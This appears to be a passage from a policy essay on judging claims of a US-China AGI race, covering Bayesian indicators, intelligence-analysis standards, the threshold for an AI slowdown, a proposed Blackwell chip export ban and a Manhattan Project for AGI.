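A sign of a race is useful only if it is much more likely when a race exists than when it does not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Chinese government is secretly organising a crash programme. Large new data centres would be 90 per cent likely if it were, but perhaps 80 per cent likely even if it were not, because companies need them. Seeing them should raise the estimate only to 33 per cent.

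Suppose leading researchers from several competing companies stop publishing and move to one state laboratory. If that were 50 per cent likely with a secret programme and 5 per cent likely without one, an observer who initially put the chance of a secret programme at 30 per cent should raise it to 81 per cent after seeing the move, or lower it to 18 per cent after watching carefully and not seeing it.

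| Indicator | What it could show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | How much AI a country can train and run | Smuggled chips, chips rented in foreign data centres, more efficient software |
| Data centres | The size and timing of an expansion | What the computers are for; work spread over many sites |
| State spending | How much priority leaders give to AI | Secret budgets and company money |
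| Researchers who stop publishing | A move to secret work | Programmes that let researchers keep publishing minor results; ordinary commercial secrecy looks the same |
| Model tests | What released models can do | Unreleased models, and skills the tests do not cover |

These indicators are better evidence of capability than of intent. To learn about intent, Belfield suggests human and cyber espionage against a rival's officials and researchers. Several indicators can also have one cause. A fall in chip prices could lead to larger stocks of chips, more data centres and better test scores in the same year, and an analyst who counted these as three separate signs of a race would become far too confident.

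Migration is another possible indicator. In 2022 Belfield cited research showing that more than 85 per cent of Chinese PhD students in the United States intended to stay, and generally did. If many of them suddenly went home to join the same few projects, their return would be worth investigating, although a change in American visa rules could also explain it.

Analysts should write down in advance which observations would lower their estimate. Otherwise they may dismiss contrary evidence, as American officials did in the Second World War when they took German physicists' open publications as a trick.

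### Stating and checking the forecast

A race claim has to be specific before anyone can assign it a probability. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much, and for how long. It also asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, so these questions are not just a way of dismissing the danger.

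American intelligence agencies already have rules for most of what should be required of a race claim. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to state how likely an event is, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and report significant disagreements between agencies. Where appropriate, analysts should also say what new evidence would change their judgement. If the agencies applied these rules to a race claim, readers would learn whether an agency had observed that China was racing or had assumed it.

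The standards divide probabilities into seven ranges with fixed names. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. These ranges are too wide for some decisions. If a crash programme needs a probability of 63 per cent, a president who is told the outcome is "likely" cannot tell whether to start one. Even an "unlikely" forecast could justify an export control.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether more exact probabilities contain real information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about 380 questions in a government-sponsored tournament, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. When they rounded the forecasts to seven categories, accuracy consistently fell. They also recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs put the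 chance of success at about 30 per cent but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

Analysts' confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability they assign. Most people would be very confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst might also put the chance of a secret Chinese programme at 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because one good source could change the estimate completely. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, but finding out more is worthwhile only in the second.

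Officials often confuse how likely an event is with how confident they are in that judgement. National Intelligence University (2024) found that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq used confidence levels without explaining them, and that later guidance had still not settled what they meant. It notes that calling an invasion almost certain and then expressing low confidence in that judgement makes no sense. A president would learn more from a short explanation of what is missing, such as "we have no source inside the leadership", than from the phrase "moderate confidence".

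Forecasting tournaments can show whose probabilities deserve trust, but only on questions that can be settled within a reasonable time, such as whether China will produce a given number of advanced chips next year. Dissenting agencies should give their own probabilities and explain what would change their minds. This would have helped the public judge the claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes. Outside reviewers can also help if, unlike Team B's members, they do not all lean the same way.

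An action based on a forecast should also end on a set date unless officials show that the forecast still holds. A promise to review the action is weaker, because the people running a programme usually want it to continue, and after a review it continues by default.

None of this protects analysts whose leaders want a particular answer. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that political pressure is undermining the neutrality the intelligence standards are meant to guarantee. Leaders can also ignore a careful estimate, as Trump did over Iran. Publishing as much of the forecast as possible at least makes it easier for others to notice when they do.

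### Claims that there is no race, or that slowing down is safe

People who deny that there is a race are also making a forecast, and should meet the same standard. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". That is useful evidence about the government's aims, but those aims could change, and a Chinese company could reach AGI without being told to.

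If Chan's testimony persuaded an official that p was only 10 per cent, the official should still support gathering information, and the case for better security would be borderline. On the illustrative numbers, 10 per cent is far too low to justify a crash programme, though Belfield worries that people will call for one once they think a rival's chances are higher than that.

The case for a slowdown also depends on a forecast. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down enough to gain a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster without America losing its lead.

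The test for a slowdown has the same form as the test for a race claim. Let q be the probability that slowing down is safe, G the harm that the extra time would then prevent, D the damage if China instead uses the time to take the lead, and k the other costs. Slowing down is better when

q > (k + D) / (G + D).

Suppose G is 30 and k is 5. Someone who thinks a lost lead would be fairly easy to win back might set D at 20, and should require q to be above 0.50. Someone who thinks the loss would be permanent might set D at 100, and should require q to be above 0.81. If that person also thinks uncontrolled AI would be just as bad, and raises G to 100, the threshold falls to 0.53.

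Amodei's forecast requires at least three things: American companies coordinate, China stays behind, and researchers use the time well. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 51 per cent. The second looks the least likely, because a year's delay could use up the entire American lead at the frontier.

Amodei proposes tightening chip controls and seeking an agreement with China, but these policies may interfere with each other. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, in which he had asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making machines to China. Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejected a complete pause and welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline should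 come before the larger agreement because it takes little to set up and would help show whether China keeps its promises.

### A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China

By early December 2026, Congress was close to banning sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The ban would last at least 18 months, but the government could still allow H200 sales case by case.

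Support for the bills grew after allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The allegations may be a good reason to check where Nvidia's chips have gone, but they are not evidence that China has moved closer to AGI, so they should hardly change p.

However, the case for the ban depends on only part of the race claim. It holds even if China's leaders are not seeking AGI, provided that Chinese companies or armed forces would use better chips to build something dangerous sooner than they otherwise could. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor that the United States could control. Liang's complaint about DeepSeek's shortage of chips also suggests that access to chips matters.

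The weaker part of the case is whether a ban on chip exports would work. Chinese companies can buy H200s when the government allows it, rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that controls on computing power may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI. Open models need less computing power to use, and China's factories can supply data that its competitors lack. A ban might therefore slow the most advanced Chinese models without much effect on AI in manufacturing.

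The ban would also change less than it seems to. It would put the Trump administration's existing chip controls into law, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the act's Senate sponsor, so its additional benefit, cost and provocation should all be fairly small. If c and h are both 1, the threshold is 33 per cent when the ban prevents 5 per cent of the loss, and 67 per cent when it prevents 2 per cent. The case for the ban therefore depends on a difference of a few percentage points in its effectiveness, which nobody has measured well.

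A temporary ban is defensible on this evidence. Congress could also learn more about e from reports that the House version would require. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary of that version, lists an assessment of how chip exports affect China's military and cyber capabilities, and another of China's own chip production. But Congress would receive these reports after imposing the ban, and "at least 18 months" sets a minimum term, not an end date, so the ban would stay in force even if the reports showed it was not working. Congress should instead let it lapse after 18 months unless the reports support renewing it.

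The Senate bill also orders a strategy to win the AI race against China, and so assumes that there is a race. Congress could first ask the intelligence agencies how likely it is that China is trying to reach AGI before the United States, and what would change their answer.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a crash programme needs much stronger evidence than the government's Genesis Mission for scientific AI. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission gave no specific funding plans, so Congress cannot easily work out the programme's cost. Belfield estimated in 2022 that a programme as large relative to the economy as the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. The Genesis Mission is far smaller. Federal agencies had committed just over $5 billion to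 it by July 2026, according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Much of its research would also be useful whatever China does.

With an illustrative threshold of 63 per cent, officials would have to be about 89 per cent sure of each of the four steps in the forecast. Public evidence falls far short of that for China's intent, and Chan's testimony suggests the opposite. Supporters could base the argument on Chinese companies instead of China's intent, but three steps at 80 per cent each would still give a combined probability of only 51 per cent.

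The claim that China would get there first without an American crash programme is also weak. American companies lead on most tests and already spend heavily. Anthropic, which takes competition from China seriously, describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and thinks their main task is to avoid wasting it. If that is right, a government programme would prevent less than the 40 per cent of the predicted loss assumed in the table. If it prevented 20 per cent, the threshold would be 83 per cent.

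The programme would also have no clear stopping point. The commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as quoted by MeriTalk. People could argue for years about whether a system met that definition, and the programme could keep growing meanwhile.

Congress could still prepare in case the forecast is right. It could pay for better intelligence on Chinese AI, protect American models from theft, and have officials plan a larger programme without starting it. It should also decide now what would justify starting one. A reasonable condition would be strong evidence from at least two independent sources that the Chinese state had combined its best researchers and chips in one project, along with a published estimate, including any dissents, that American companies would probably lose to it.
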